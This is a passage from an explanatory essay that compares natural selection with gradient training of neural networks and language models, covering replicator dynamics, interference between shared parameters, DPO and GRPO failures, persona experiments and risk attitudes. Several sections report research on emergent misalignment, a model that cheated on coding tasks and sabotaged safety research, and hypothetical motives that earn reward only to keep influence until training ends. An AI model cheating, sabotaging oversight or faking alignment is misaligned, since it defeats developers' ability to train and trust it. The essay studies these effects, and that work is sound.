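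The learner then had a third option, to forfeit the round, which always paid −1. Forfeiting is never better than heads or tails, so a sensible learner should be able to ignore it. Hedge's regret remained constant, but the gradient's regret now grew in proportion to the number of rounds, so it kept losing a fixed amount per round however long the game lasted.

Suppose that when the opponent switches, the learner plays heads with probability 0.98, and tails and forfeiting with probability 0.01 each. Heads now has a payoff of −1 and tails a payoff of 1. The logit of tails gains on that of heads at a rate of 2 under copying, but only about 0.04 under the gradient. The gradient rate is small because tails has so little probability, and because the payoff of heads is almost exactly the mean, since the learner nearly always plays it. Forfeiting is rare and its payoff is close to the mean, so its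 logit hardly moves. It keeps some probability that it would have lost under copying, and Hennes and colleagues found that its presence also leaves more probability on heads.

Neural Replicator Dynamics corrects this by changing one line of the algorithm. The ordinary method multiplies each option's payoff advantage by the gradient of its probability with respect to the network's parameters. The new method uses the gradient of the option's logit instead, which removes the factor x_i. With a separate logit for each option, the result is identical to Hedge. In a network, it only approximates the replicator equation, because a step that changes one logit also changes others.

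Hennes and colleagues tried both methods with small neural networks on two simplified forms of poker and a bidding card game, reversing the sign of all rewards every 330,000 training steps. In all three games, the new method came closer to an equilibrium, where no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy, and approached it faster.

*Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) describes a drawback of dropping the extra factor, which appears when the learner can't see every payoff. Usually it sees only the payoff of the option it picked, and to avoid neglecting rare options, the estimate has to divide that payoff by the option's probability. The factor x_i in the ordinary gradient cancels this division. Neural Replicator Dynamics lacks that factor, so the payoff from one try of an option with probability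 0.001 is multiplied by a thousand, along with any random variation in it.

Morrill and colleagues compared the methods on two simple control tasks, catching a falling ball and balancing a pole on a cart. They put an adjustable limit on the division. With no limit, the copying-like method was clearly less reliable at catching the ball, but with the strongest limit it nearly matched the ordinary gradient. It did substantially worse than the ordinary gradient at balancing the pole. The comparison favoured the ordinary gradient because both methods used the learning rate that suited the ordinary gradient best and neither task had payoffs that changed.

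Luck affects a large population less than a single learner. If a million firms each choose a road, an option with a share of 0.001 has a thousand users at once, and their good and bad luck largely averages out. A single learner that picks the option at the same rate would need about a million choices to try it a thousand times.

### Where improvement comes from

The same factor governs how fast the mean payoff rises. With fixed payoffs, the rates are

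copying: sum of x_i (u_i − mean payoff)²

gradient: sum of x_i² (u_i − mean payoff)²

The first sum is the variance of payoffs in the population. By a theorem of the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher, the mean rises at a rate equal to this variance. *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* (Otwinowski and LaMont, 2019) restates the theorem for the replicator equation. In the example with payoffs of 1, 0.9 and 0, the rate is 0.176 under copying and 0.062 under the gradient. The ratio between the two rates is far larger when the good option is rare. If one of two options has a payoff 10 higher than the other but a share of 0.001, the mean rises at a rate of about 0.1 under copying and 0.0002 under the gradient.

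Both sums are zero if one option has all the probability, or if all the options in use earn the same reward. Training by reward therefore has the same limit that Alchian saw in selection, because it can only increase the frequency of behaviour that already occurs.

Supervised training works by gradient steps as well, but it is free of this limit. Here a person or a dataset supplies the correct option c, and the training score is the logarithm of its probability. The slopes are then

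for the correct option: dy_c/dt = 1 − x_c

for every other option: dy_i/dt = −x_i

Supervised training pushes hardest on the correct option when its share is close to zero. Suppose there are two options, with a reward of 1 for the correct one and 0 for the other. Raising the correct option's share from 0.1 per cent to 10 per cent takes about 500 units of time under the softmax policy gradient, 4.7 under copying and 2.4 under supervised training. So the policy gradient's slowness with rare options comes from learning through rewards for the model's own choices, not from the use of gradient steps.

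In experiments by Barzdukas and colleagues, supervised training produced the variation, and reward then selected from it. They used Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small language model from Google, and multiple-choice questions with a label, A or B, at the top. They trained the model on 1,500 sample answers, half from "Alice", who answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and half from "Bob", who does the reverse. The original model did not call itself by either name, but after this training it opened about half its answers with each.

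They then trained the model on questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers regardless of the name. The probability of Alice rose to nearly 1. Accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent under label A and fell from 40 per cent to zero under label B, where Alice refuses. This second stage used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common gradient method that compares the rewards of several answers to the same prompt. Here it compared eight, and if all eight earn the same reward, GRPO has nothing to reinforce. If the reward stage had come first, it could not have selected Alice, because she would not yet have existed.

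### What the unifying results assume

Several results describe selection and gradient training with the same mathematics. Each result depends on particular assumptions, though people sometimes cite them as proof that the two are the same process.

For a single choice, the natural gradient is the closest link between the gradient step and the copying step. An ordinary gradient step gives the most improvement per unit of change in the logits, while a natural gradient step gives the most per unit of change in the probabilities, as measured by Fisher information, a standard statistical measure. Adding 2.3 to one logit might raise an option's probability from 0.1 to 1 per cent, or from 50 to 91 per cent. These steps are equally long in logits, but the first hardly changes what the learner does. The ordinary gradient therefore gives it little weight, whereas the natural gradient gives it more because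 it is a short step in probabilities. As Barzdukas and colleagues note, this correction cancels the factor x_i exactly, and natural gradient ascent on the logits is the replicator equation.

This equivalence holds only if each option has a fixed payoff or the payoffs have a special structure. Harper and Safyan (2020), in *Momentum Accelerates Evolutionary Dynamics*, explain that when payoffs depend on what others do, the replicator equation climbs the mean payoff if payoffs are linear in the shares and symmetric, meaning that option i earns as much against option j as j earns against i. In general, the equation need not climb any quantity. In rock-paper-scissors with equal stakes for a win and a loss, for example, the mean payoff is zero whatever the shares are.

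An equation the biologist Russell Lande developed in the 1970s describes how a population's average for a measurable trait, such as body size, changes. The change equals the variance of the trait times the slope of the logarithm of mean fitness. With several traits, a table of variances and covariances replaces the single variance. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, calls this literally gradient ascent.

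The toy network from earlier had two parameters, with slopes of 3 and −1. In a large population of such networks, with fitness equal to the score and a variance of 0.01 in each parameter, selection would move the parameters' averages by 0.03 and −0.01 per unit of time. A gradient step with a step size of 0.01 moves a single network's parameters by the same amounts. But if all the networks had the same value for the second parameter, selection could not move it, while the gradient step still would.

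Otwinowski and LaMont derive a version of Lande's equation from the replicator equation by assuming that the traits are normally distributed. They also show that selection reduces the variance it depends on. Near a peak with a curvature of 1, selection alone would halve a variance of 0.01 in 100 units of time. Mutation or the mixing of genes has to restore the variance, while an engineer can set the step size to any value.

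Selection can also follow a gradient without a broad population. Suppose a parent leaves one exact copy and one slightly mutated copy, and only one of them survives. The mutant's chance of survival is about one half, plus a small amount proportional to its gain in score. The one half adds nothing to the average step, because every mutation is as likely as its opposite. The small amount makes mutations that raise the score more likely to survive, so the average step follows the gradient.

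This argument works only if the score doesn't change over time, traits vary continuously, mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction, and genes don't mix between lines of descent. It extends to a large population if each mutation either spreads to everyone or disappears before the next one arises.

Even then, only the average steps agree. In stochastic gradient descent, if the slopes of two parameters always rise and fall together from one example to the next, the sampling noise moves both parameters together. The noise from random mutation has no such pattern. Grimmer proves that stochastic gradient descent can faithfully simulate evolution if one adds a particular kind of noise, which depends on the mutation rate and on how the variance changes. The proof is for organisms that reproduce asexually, have continuous genes and mutate at random. Ordinary training does not add this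 noise. To simulate evolution, Adam, a common optimiser for neural networks, also needs a change to how it carries momentum from one step to the next.

The Price equation is the most general of these results and assumes the least. It splits any change in a population's average into two parts:

change in average = covariance of fitness and trait + average of (fitness × change in trait)

Here fitness is relative, with a mean of 1. The first part, the covariance, comes from some members leaving more copies than others, and the second comes from changes in the members themselves. If we score the delivery firms as 1 for the northern road and 0 for the southern, their relative fitnesses are 1.2 and 0.8. The covariance is then 0.1, which is the rise from 50 to 60 per cent. A network in training is a population of one, so its relative fitness is 1, the covariance is zero, and the whole gradient step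 falls into the second part.

If we instead treat the options within a policy as the population, the change moves into the first part, but only because fitness now means an option's new share divided by its old share, whatever caused the change. In the three-option example, the second option would count as fitter than the first, although its reward is lower.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, builds a general formula on this equation. Change equals a force, usually the slope of performance, multiplied by a metric that rescales it, plus terms for bias and noise. In natural selection, the metric is the population's table of variances and covariances. In Newton's method, which takes smaller steps where the slope changes quickly, it comes from the curvature of performance, and in plain gradient descent it is constant. Frank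 says the law is a way of dividing up change, not an empirical hypothesis. Grimmer objects that it is "taxonomic rather than generative", since it sorts the parts of an algorithm without identifying which evolutionary process, if any, would produce them. That seems right for this comparison, because copying and the softmax policy gradient both fit Frank's formula but can differ in which of two options gains on the other.

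### Whether gradient descent counts as selection

People disagree about whether to call gradient descent a kind of selection. Those who do can point to Frank's formula and to the fact that both processes keep whatever raises the score, without foresight. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept this similarity in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but they stress the differences. Natural selection had to fit everything it learned about building humans into a genome of about 750 megabytes, at a handful of bits per generation, whereas training computes a slope for each of billions of parameters on every batch of text. Replying to CuriousApe11's forum question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), Steven Byrnes argues that evolution mostly designed the learning algorithm that brains run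 during a lifetime. On that view, the counterpart of evolution is the developers' search for architectures and reward functions, and a training run is closer to one animal's learning. Byrnes acknowledges that others, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, give lifetime learning a smaller role. Agreeing on the term would not tell us whether trained networks avoid dominated options, because the proof for the gradient relied on a separate logit for each option, and a real network can't adjust its logits one at a time.

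## Shared parameters: how training one behaviour changes others

In a language model, the same parameters determine the next word in a chat about cooking and in a computer program, so a training step meant to improve one can change the other. The direction and size of the change depend on how the gradients of the two behaviours align.

### The overlap of two gradients

Take the toy network with two parameters again. Suppose that in situation A, the slopes (3, −1) describe how the log-odds of the better option respond to the parameters. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio between an option's probability and its alternative's, so zero means an even chance. Training in situation A moves the parameters in proportion to 3 and −1. In situation B the log-odds depend on the same two parameters, but with other slopes. Multiplying the matching slopes and adding the products gives the overlap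 of the two gradients:

| Slopes in situation B | Overlap with (3, −1) | Effect on the better option in B |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 6 − 1 = 5 | more likely |
| (1, 3) | 3 − 3 = 0 | no change |
| (−1, 2) | −3 − 2 = −5 | less likely |

For small steps, the general rule is

change in B = step size × training signal in A × overlap of the gradients of A and B

The training signal is how strongly training pushes behaviour in A. If training covers many situations, their effects on B add up, each weighted by how often the situation occurs. The table of overlaps between every pair of situations is called the tangent kernel. If every situation had its own parameters, the overlaps between different situations would be zero.

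Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use this rule to study fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model. The kernel usually changes slowly during fine-tuning with small steps, so it works as a measure of how similarly the network treats two inputs. They illustrate it with a small network that learns to read handwritten digits. A step on an image of a 4 makes the label "4" more likely for other images of a 4 and for images of a 9, which look similar, but has little effect on digits that look different. After many steps, the network gives noticeably too much probability to "9" for images of a 4 and to "4" for images of a 9. The same happens with 5s and 3s.

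Overlap is also what makes training useful. Without it, a network would learn nothing about any image outside its training data.

### One parameter for two situations

The simplest harmful case has one parameter, t, and two situations. The network is in the common situation 90 per cent of the time, and the log-odds of the better option there are t. The rest of the time it is in the rarer situation, where the log-odds are −t/2. In both situations, the better option is worth 1 more than the worse one. The gradients of the log-odds are 1 and −1/2, so their overlap is −1/2, and any step that helps in one situation hurts in the other.

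If p is the probability of the better option in the common situation and q is its probability in the rarer one, the slope of the average reward is

0.9 × p(1 − p) − 0.05 × q(1 − q)

At t = 0 both probabilities are one half and the slope is about 0.21, so training raises t. As p approaches 1, the common situation has less left to gain, so its term in the slope shrinks. Near t = 6 the two terms are equal, at about 0.0023 each, and training stops.

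| | Common situation | Rarer situation |
|---|---|---|
| Better option chosen before training | 50% | 50% |
| Better option chosen after training | 99.7% | 5% |

The worse option in the rarer situation is strictly dominated, yet the trained network chooses it about 95 per cent of the time. Unlike in the slow removal of dominated options described earlier, further training would not help, because the average reward, about 0.90, is already the highest that any value of t can give.

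Raising the stakes in the rarer situation only partly corrects the network's choices there. If the better option there were worth 9 more than the worse one, the two situations would matter equally overall. Training would then settle near t = 2.1, and the network would still choose the worse option in the rarer situation 74 per cent of the time, because t has twice as much influence on the common situation. The outcome also depends on where training starts. With the original stakes, if t started below about −6, it would keep falling, and the reward would approach only 0.1 as the network came to choose correctly in the rarer situation and wrongly in the common one.

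A separate parameter for the rarer situation would solve the problem completely, though very slowly if its effect were weak. Suppose a second parameter, s, makes the log-odds of the better option in that situation −t/2 + s/10, and both parameters start at zero. The probability of that option first falls from 50 to 10 per cent in about 140 units of time, then takes more than 15,000 units to return to 50 per cent.

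Large networks are more like this last version. With billions of parameters, the gradients for two situations almost never point in exactly opposite directions, so some change to the parameters would improve both. Conflicts are therefore more likely to resolve slowly than to last, provided that training includes both situations. If training leaves one out, it won't correct any damage to the network's behaviour in that situation.

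### Genes have side effects too

Selection also has side effects like these, because genes can affect several traits at once, which biologists call pleiotropy. One copy of the sickle-cell variant of a haemoglobin gene gives some protection against malaria, but two copies cause a serious blood disease. Selection can't preserve the protection and remove the disease if no available variant separates them.

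The same conflict would arise in a population of networks that differed only in t, because a variant that spreads because of one trait also spreads its other traits. Under the replicator equation, the variants with t near 6 would take over because they have the highest fitness, and they would choose badly in the rarer situation, as the single trained network does. If the rarer situation never arose during selection, the variants with the highest t would win and do even worse there.

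Evolution gets its own version of separate parameters when a copying error duplicates a gene, because each copy can then specialise in one of the original's effects.

Selection still differs from training a single network in two ways. A population can start with variants on both sides of t = −6, so it doesn't get stuck on the wrong side as a single network can. Copying also leaves the copied variant unchanged. Suppose one network in a million chooses well in both situations. It earns nearly 1 while the rest earn 0.90, so under the replicator equation it and its copies would make up half the population after about 140 units of time. Changes to the other networks can't damage its good behaviour in the meantime, whereas training a single network for the common situation can overwrite good behaviour in the rarer one.

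Gradient-based training can build a network that handles both situations even if no such network existed at the start. But the result may combine behaviours in a way that nobody has seen before. With selection and exact copying, the winner is a variant that was already present, so someone could have tested it in the rarer situation beforehand.

### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common way to train language models on human preferences. Each example contains a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer, and training widens the gap between the logarithms of their probabilities. The gap can widen even if both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls a fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood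 displacement".

If answers were single words with separate logits, this could not happen. A step would raise the preferred word's logit and lower the rejected word's by the same amount, and the preferred word would always gain. In real models, the logits of different words depend on the same internal numbers. Suppose a model can answer a question with "Yes", "No" or "Never", and training adjusts a single internal number, h. Raising h by 1 adds 1 to the logit of "Yes", subtracts 1 from that of "No" and subtracts 2 from that of the more emphatic "Never". To teach the model to prefer "No" to "Never", training has to raise h:

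| | Before | After raising h by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| "No" (preferred) | 90% | 57% |
| "Never" (rejected) | 1% | 0.2% |
| "Yes" | 9% | 42% |

The training met its objective by raising "No" from 90 to about 245 times as likely as "Never", but its main effect is that the model now often gives the opposite answer.

Razin and colleagues observed the same effect in real models. They trained each of three language models, with between one and eight billion parameters, on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement, using one-word answers. The preferred word's probability dropped by at least 0.21 in every case they tried. When they trained the smallest model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. Some of these shifts were harmless, as when probability moved from "Yes"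 to "yes".

They also used preference training to try to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, refuse unsafe requests. But its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to answers that complied. This displacement was worst for pairs of answers whose internal representations in the model were similar. Removing those pairs from the data prevented the loss of refusals more effectively than adding ordinary supervised training on the preferred answers.

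Displacement does not seem to correct itself. In the experiments in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63 per cent of the preferred answers that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three passes. With a modified training score that resists these drops, the figure was 4.21 per cent.

Training one answer can change the probabilities of others even without shared parameters. Ren and Sutherland describe a "squeezing effect" that occurs even with separate logits when training penalises an unlikely answer. Suppose three answers have probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 per cent, and training penalises the last. A step of size 0.1 changes the probabilities to about 90.8, 8.4 and 0.8 per cent. The middle answer loses probability even though training didn't penalise it, because probability moves to the answer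 that was already most likely. This helps to explain why DPO can make the desired answers less likely if it runs too long.

DPO's score depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, so it can improve without the preferred answer becoming more likely. GRPO is a fairer test because it directly rewards correct answers. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested single GRPO steps on mathematics problems. For each problem, they sampled eight answers from a small model, made one update, measured how the likelihood of the correct answers had changed, and then reset the model. The likelihood of many correct answers rose very little, and for one model a significant portion became less likely.

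The affected problems tended to have wrong answers that were nearly right, such as a sound solution in the wrong format. Penalising every word of such an answer also penalises the steps it shares with correct ones. When the researchers removed the penalties, the likelihood of many correct answers rose several times as much, but the resulting model's average test score was 1.3 per cent lower, so the penalties had also helped.

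The effect can build up over a training run. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions using a search engine in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*. Between about steps 60 and 120, rewards rose while the likelihood of correct answers declined. The likelihood then fell sharply, the gradients grew out of control and training collapsed. By step 140, about 60 per cent of the wrong answers began with a search as good as the one in a correct answer, and GRPO penalised that search along with the mistake that followed it.

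A falling likelihood can be harmless, because the model may be giving equally correct answers in different words. The rising rewards in the middle of this run fit that explanation, but the collapse does not. A penalty that applied only when an answer lost likelihood kept the training stable.

### Progress on one problem at the expense of another

Interference also occurs between separate problems. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), reward training raised the average accuracy of language models but reduced the share of problems they could solve at least once in 256 attempts. As the models got better at some problems, correct solutions to others became less likely.

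*ReSI-Math* (2026) reports one case in which a model was trained on one problem after another and then trained again on an earlier problem. The extra training raised its success on that problem from 11 to 16 out of 16 attempts, but its success on a family of related problems that it had already mastered fell from 64 to 23 out of 64.

The order of training also matters. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) compares models trained on chat before mathematics with models trained in the reverse order. In both orders, training on the second subject typically lowered performance on the first, and training on the first sometimes made the second harder to learn. The second stage's training data did not include the first subject, so no training signal countered the drop in performance.

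A network trained on two problems may not improve steadily on both. In *POPE* (2026), a hard problem stopped improving when training also included an unrelated easy one. One possible reason is that the reward formula makes a problem's training signal proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the network's success rate on that problem. A problem that the network solves half the time therefore produces a signal about 250 times as strong as one that it solves once in a thousand attempts. If their gradients conflict even slightly, the easy problem's signal can cancel progress on the hard one.

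These results show that interference occurs, but most come from small or medium-sized models and from researchers who were looking for it. They don't measure how much interference remains after a large developer mixes many kinds of data and repairs the failures it notices.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Training can change behaviour that seems unrelated to the training examples. A model trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests can come to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *The persona selection model*, a paper from Claude's maker, Anthropic, reports that when the company trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, the model also sabotaged safety research.

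In terms of the kernel, the gradient for writing insecure code must overlap with the gradient for talking about world domination. Measurements inside models fit this description. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared a model's internal activity before and after narrow training. The changes on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts had moderate to high overlap. The resulting misalignment was uneven, and the model's internal activity on a test prompt before the narrow training helped predict how badly it would answer that prompt afterwards. They also tried different training schedules, but found no strong example of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

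The gradients may overlap because the model already contains whole characters and training changes which of them it tends to produce.

### Groups of answers that rise and fall together

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, use gradient overlaps to find the units that reward training strengthens or weakens. Rewarding one answer changes the log-probability of another by the product of the step size, the reward advantage and the overlap of the two answers' gradients. Huang and colleagues call a group of answers a strategy if the answers overlap positively with one another and similarly with everything else. This definition ignores what the answers mean, but among correct solutions to mathematics problems, pairs that used the same method overlapped far more than pairs that used different methods, whose overlaps were weak or negative. A reward for one algebraic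 solution therefore strengthens algebraic solutions in general.

Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on step size and answer length, GRPO and two related methods concentrate nearly all the probability on one strategy for each question. They blame this narrowing for the sudden drops in accuracy that often occur late in training. To prevent it, they prompt the model to use several strategies and keep any one from dominating. This improved benchmark results by up to 13.4 percentage points over strong existing methods.

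Here, a strategy has much the same role as an option in the earlier sections, except that it can affect behaviour in many situations. For example, in the experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues with Alice and Bob, who each answer only under their own label, rewarding correct answers under label A eliminated correct answers under label B.

The questions under the two labels were identical, so the model had not lost the knowledge it needed. When the researchers rewarded answers under label B instead, the Bob persona became dominant and accuracy under label A collapsed. Alice's probability doubled, so accuracy under label A should have doubled too, but it rose only from 40 to 63 per cent. The researchers attribute this to their testing method, which always took the model's most likely answer and so exaggerated small differences between the personas. In preliminary tests that sampled answers at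 random, accuracy did double, from 30 to 60 per cent.

Both personas are worse than a policy that answers under both labels. The original model had such a policy, which was about 65 per cent accurate, but the supervised stage replaced it with the personas Alice and Bob. The reward stage selected the better of the two for label A and never restored the original policy.

A larger version of the experiment shows more clearly that the choice of persona is shared between situations. It used six labels and twenty personas, each of which answered under three labels and refused under the other three. The researchers then rewarded correct answers under labels A, D and F. Only one persona answers under all three of those labels, and its probability rose to nearly 1. Accuracy under the other three labels fell to zero. If the model had learned a separate choice for each label, all ten personas that answer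 under label A would have done equally well there.

Another version used years as labels. One persona answered questions up to 2024 and refused later ones, while two others had cutoffs of 2025 and 2026. The 2024 persona started with a probability of 78 per cent. Reward training on 2025 questions raised the 2025 persona's probability to 81 per cent, and further training on 2026 questions raised the 2026 persona's to 96 per cent. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout, so each round of training improved accuracy only for the year it covered.

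The basic result also held for three other models, including one with 27 billion parameters, and for personas that differed in the language they reasoned in instead of their names. The researchers built these personas on purpose and used explicit labels, so the experiments show that training can select among whole dispositions, but not how often it does so in ordinary models.

### The behavioral selection model

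Barzdukas and colleagues describe their mechanism as a special case of the behavioral selection model, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris set out in December 2025. That model concerns cognitive patterns, which are recurring computations inside a network that influence its actions, such as a motive or a rule of thumb. In the model, a pattern is more likely to survive if it leads to actions in training that cause the same pattern to keep its influence when people use the finished system.

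A programming assistant whose reward depends on passing automatic tests could learn several different patterns. One aims at the reward itself. Another has some unrelated long-term goal and earns reward only to keep its influence until after training. A third is a mix of habits that happen to work, such as pleasing the user and writing special code for the test cases. All three can produce the same behaviour in training, so the reward gives no reason to expect one more than another, but they could lead to very different behaviour once the tests are gone.

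The selection model therefore needs a prior, an estimate of how likely each pattern was before reward had any effect. The prior is especially important for gradient training because, unlike copying, gradient training favours the more common of two equally successful options.

When tasks share parameters, varied training can favour general motives over local habits. Suppose training covers 100 kinds of task. The gradients for a general motive, such as seeking reward, overlap fully across all of them, while each local habit affects only one. If the signals are equally strong, one step on every task strengthens the general motive 100 times as much as any single habit. This works only if the motive already influences some actions, and only while it leads to more reward than the habits do, so it stops once the habits get full reward.

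The behavioral selection model also leaves out causes that could matter more than selection. An AI system that reflects on its own motives may change them. Systems that remember past work and communicate with one another could develop something like a culture, and their motives might then change while people are using them. Reflection and culture also shape human motives, which is why selection in the ancestral environment leaves much of human motivation unexplained.

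### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that the dispositions come from characters, or personas, that a language model learns to simulate. The model first learns to predict text written by and about many kinds of people, and it has to be able to simulate them to do this well. Later training on conversations strengthens and refines one persona, the Assistant. On this account, training on a certain answer should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer.

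A small calculation shows how this could produce emergent misalignment. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 99 per cent to a helpful Assistant and 1 per cent to a malicious one. The helpful character would write insecure code unasked 0.1 per cent of the time, and the malicious one half the time. After one such answer, Bayes' rule raises the malicious character's probability from 1 to about 83 per cent. If the user had instead asked for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson, and both characters would comply half the time, the same answer would be no evidence of malice and the probability would stay at 1 per cent.

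Experiments support the second half of this calculation. When researchers change the training prompts to ask explicitly for the insecure code, the model no longer becomes broadly misaligned, although the code is the same. This technique is called inoculation prompting.

Bayes' rule multiplies each character's probability by how well that character predicted the answer, then divides by the average across characters. The yearly copying of delivery routes uses the same arithmetic, with earnings in place of predictive success. If fine-tuning worked this way, gradient training would be equivalent to selection with copying among whole characters. Marks and colleagues discuss this view but consider it somewhat too strong for the evidence.

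Part of their evidence comes from a study of OpenAI's GPT-4o, in which one pattern of internal activity had the strongest control over emergent misalignment. The same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so the narrow training seems to have strengthened an existing pattern. Marks and colleagues warn that such findings may be biased, because researchers could find it easier to recognise patterns left over from the first stage of training than new ones.

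Other evidence suggests that training a model to write the Assistant's replies also changes how it predicts the user's words. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received a user's message that assigned one of two tasks by coin toss, with heads for a task the model usually prefers and tails for a harmful one. The message broke off just before the result. The model continued it with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent of the time, and it showed the same tendency in many variants. Before its conversation training, the model typically gave the two results about equal chances.

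If the persona selection model is right, any coherence in an assistant's preferences comes partly from the people and characters in its training text, who can be inconsistent. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour personas explain. Reward training can produce goal-directed behaviour without human text, as it did in programs that learned chess and Go from scratch, so enough of it might give a language model goals that belong to no persona. Developers greatly expanded reward training during 2025. By early 2026, Marks and colleagues had not noticed the persona selection model becoming a worse guide to assistants' behaviour, although they think it plausible that it will.

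## Risks that strike all copies at once: growth versus average reward

So far, luck has mattered mainly as noise that averages out. It can matter more under selection, because each generation's copies are the parents of the next, so gains and losses multiply. Suppose a safe variant multiplies its numbers by 1.4 every generation, while a risky variant multiplies its numbers by 3 in a good generation and by 0.5 in a bad one. Good and bad generations are equally likely, and a bad one hits all the risky variant's copies at once, as a drought hits a whole district.

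The risky variant multiplies by an arithmetic mean of 1.75 per generation, compared with 1.4 for the safe variant. But a good generation and a bad one together multiply it by only 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, which gives a geometric mean of √1.5 ≈ 1.22 per generation. The geometric mean determines long-run growth. After 20 generations, the safe variant has grown about 837-fold, while a risky variant with ten good and ten bad generations has grown about 58-fold.

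The average size of the risky line is still far larger, at 1.75²⁰ or about 72,600 times its starting size. But the roughly 2 per cent of runs with at least 15 good generations account for 94 per cent of that average. The risky line is ahead of the safe one in about a quarter of runs after 20 generations, and in about 7 per cent after 100.

If each copy instead has its own luck, the risky variant wins. In a large population, about half the risky copies do well and half do badly in every generation, so the line grows by a factor of almost exactly 1.75 each time.

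Gradient training on average reward favors the risky option in both cases. If the same numbers are rewards and a policy picks the risky option with probability p, the average reward is 1.4 + 0.35p, which rises with p however the draws are related. When all the choices in a batch share one draw, the risky ones earn either 1.6 more than the safe ones or 0.9 less, so single steps are noisier, but the average step is the same. Longer episodes still favor the risky option. If the reward were the size of the line after 20 generations, it would average about 72,600 for the risky line and 837 for the safe one. Rewarding the logarithm of the final size would favor the safe option instead, since the safe line scores about 6.7 and the risky line averages about 4.1.

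### Two attitudes to the same odds

In economics, the distinction between shared and separate luck goes back to Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, which asks which attitude to risk selection favours. Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations*, give a short derivation. With separate luck, a large population multiplies by the mean number of offspring each generation, so selection favours the highest mean. With shared luck, the multipliers differ between generations, and the logarithm of their product is the sum of their logarithms, so selection favours the highest mean logarithm. A single formula covers both kinds of luck:

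long-run growth rate = average over shared conditions of ln(mean offspring under those conditions)

In expected-utility theory, the value of a gamble is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The theory fits either kind of risk alone, with utility equal to the number of offspring for separate risks and to the logarithm of that number for shared ones. Sinn (2003), in *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences*, offers a proof that a population with any other preference almost certainly disappears relative to one with logarithmic utility. According to Robson, this result can hold only for shared risks.

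No single utility function of an individual's own offspring predicts what selection favours under both separate and shared risks. Suppose one gamble gives 3 or 0.5 offspring, drawn separately for each member, and another gives 3.1 or 0.6, drawn once for everyone in a generation, all at even odds. Anyone who looked only at their own chances would take the second, because both its outcomes are better. Yet a line that takes the first grows by a factor of 1.75 per generation, while a line that takes the second typically grows by a factor of about 1.36. Robson showed that selection can favour a gamble with worse odds in this way. The first gamble is not strictly dominated in the earlier sense, because a member who takes it may receive 3 in a generation when everyone with the shared gamble receives 0.6.

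The result also depends on what a payoff measures. In the replicator equation, payoffs are growth rates, which add over time instead of multiplying, so a payoff that switches between two rates has the same long-run effect as their arithmetic mean, weighted by how often each occurs, even if everyone experiences the switch together. Robatto and Szentes proved a general version of this for populations that grow continuously, which seemed to undermine Robson's result. Robson and Samuelson reply that the two results describe the same gambles in different units. Multiplying by 3 or 0.5 means growing at a rate of 1.10 or −0.69, which averages 0.20. The safe variant's rate is 0.34, so it grows faster in the long run under either description.

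They add that shared risk to fertility rates lowers growth even in continuous time if there is a delay between birth and reproduction. *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* (2017) distinguishes ordinary environmental variation, for which shared and separate risks count equally, from disasters, for which selection favours less tolerance of shared risk.

Copying therefore makes a population cautious only if payoffs are numbers of copies. Hedge, the copying-like algorithm in the matching-pennies experiment, instead adds payoffs to logits. If the risky option had payoffs of 3 or 0.5 and the safe option always had a payoff of 1.4, Hedge would eventually give more probability to the risky option, as gradient training does.

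### Behaviour that looks irrational

Shared risk can favour members who choose at random. *The Origin of Behavior* (Brennan and Lo, 2011) gives an example with two actions. In 60 per cent of generations, the first action yields three offspring and the second none. In the other 40 per cent, the results are reversed. An individual who wants offspring should always choose the first action, but a line whose members all did so would die out in the first bad generation. The line grows fastest if its members choose the first action 60 per cent of the time. Psychologists call this probability matching, and it has long puzzled them in people guessing the outcomes of a biased coin. Researchers have also observed it in ants, bees, fish and pigeons.

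If each copy's luck is separate, selection favours always taking the better action, so the puzzle disappears. A population that does this under separate luck grows 17.6 per cent faster per generation than the matching population does under shared luck, and after 50 generations it is about 3,325 times as large.

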